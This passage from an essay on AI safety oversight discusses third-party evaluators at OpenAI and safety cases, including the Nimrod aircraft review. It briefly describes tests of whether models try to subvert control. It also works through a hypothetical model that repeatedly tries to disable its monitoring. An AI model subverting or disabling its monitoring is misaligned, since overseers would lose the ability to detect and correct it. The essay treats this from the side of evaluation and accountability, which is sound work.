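| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
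| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment looks the most useful for finding unlisted risks, because OpenAI left METR fairly free to decide what to look for, though only in one training run. Transluce could find gaps in OpenAI's tests, since it will review their scope as well as their quality. Apollo's assignment covers a narrower subject, deception, though it is a good one to choose.

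The evaluators have openly described the limits on their work. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo has six people working for four months. Its head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

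Gyges (2026) argues more broadly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money could help with staffing but would not give METR more authority. Embedded evaluators can tell a company, and sometimes the public, about a hazard, but they cannot order the company to act. A law could make their access compulsory and require them to report serious findings to a regulator.

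### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. It must include the reasons the evidence is good enough, which a completed checklist can leave out. A firm can build one even when no standard lists the hazards to consider.

Apollo's work at OpenAI centres on four claims that a safety case might contain: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if models had reasoned about it, someone could have detected the reasoning.

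Writing the claims out makes it easier to see how they depend on one another. Suppose a model made ten independent attempts to disable its monitoring. If the company had a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, it would miss all ten about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). If it had only a 5% chance, it would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So a clean record of internal use is good evidence only when detection is reliable.

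The same method could expose an incomplete hazard list. The provider of the power agent would have to state as a separate claim that it had identified the serious hazards, and give reasons for believing this. Two separate searches for hazards would be some evidence, and would seem stronger than a statement that the provider had followed the standard.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* gives extracts from the official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser.

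The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took four years to produce and missed the key dangers, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the consultancy fees exceeded £3 million and that a suitable assessment would have identified risks from changes to the aircraft, including the equipment for refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

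Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that this assumption turned work on the aircraft's safety case into a "paperwork and ‘tickbox’ exercise". The people involved already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't. An AI company might make the same mistake with a model that had passed every previous test.

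The Nimrod case therefore shows that an open-ended duty can fail even when no list of hazards or presumption of conformity narrows the search. It also shows that an independent adviser needs time to look for counterevidence, and that someone in charge has to be willing to ground the aircraft. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abandon them. He welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

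### The price of an open duty

Manufacturers have a fair complaint about legal uncertainty, because a firm can prove that its log splitter stays upright on a ten-degree slope but not that it has thought of every hazard. The law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a reasonable search for hazards rather than a complete one. A standard could set the minimum, such as two separate searches, a review of known incidents and a record of rejected hazards. Some firms would do only the minimum, but even that can turn up a hazard nobody had listed, which a minimum list of controls is much less likely to do.

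Small firms would find the search harder to afford. If a proper search took 30 staff-days at €600 a day, it would cost €18,000. A company with 20 customers would have to recover €900 from each, while one with 2,000 customers would have to recover only €9. Regulators could lower the cost by maintaining a shared database of incidents, and large model developers could tell their customers about known problems such as deception. Regulators could also require less searching when the possible harm is minor. But a small company that sells an agent for a power network should not get a lighter duty just because it is small, since its agent could cause the same power cut as a large company's.

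A duty to search for unlisted risks could also take time away from basic precautions. Some British organisations held a certificate for managing information security but lacked some of the five basic controls, which suggests that this is a real possibility. A sensible standard would keep firm requirements for well-understood hazards and also require an open search for others.

Uneven enforcement may be the hardest problem to fix. One country's inspector might accept a two-page search that another would reject, so a firm could reasonably feel that the result depended on luck. Inspectors could compare their decisions more easily if every file recorded how the firm searched, who took part and which hazards they rejected. The Commission's review under Article 82 should also make orders against compliant systems more consistent. It will do less about inspectors who accept poor searches, because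 it begins only after an authority has found a risk. Even in countries with weak inspectors, liability gives firms another reason to search, at least for hazards that injure identifiable people.
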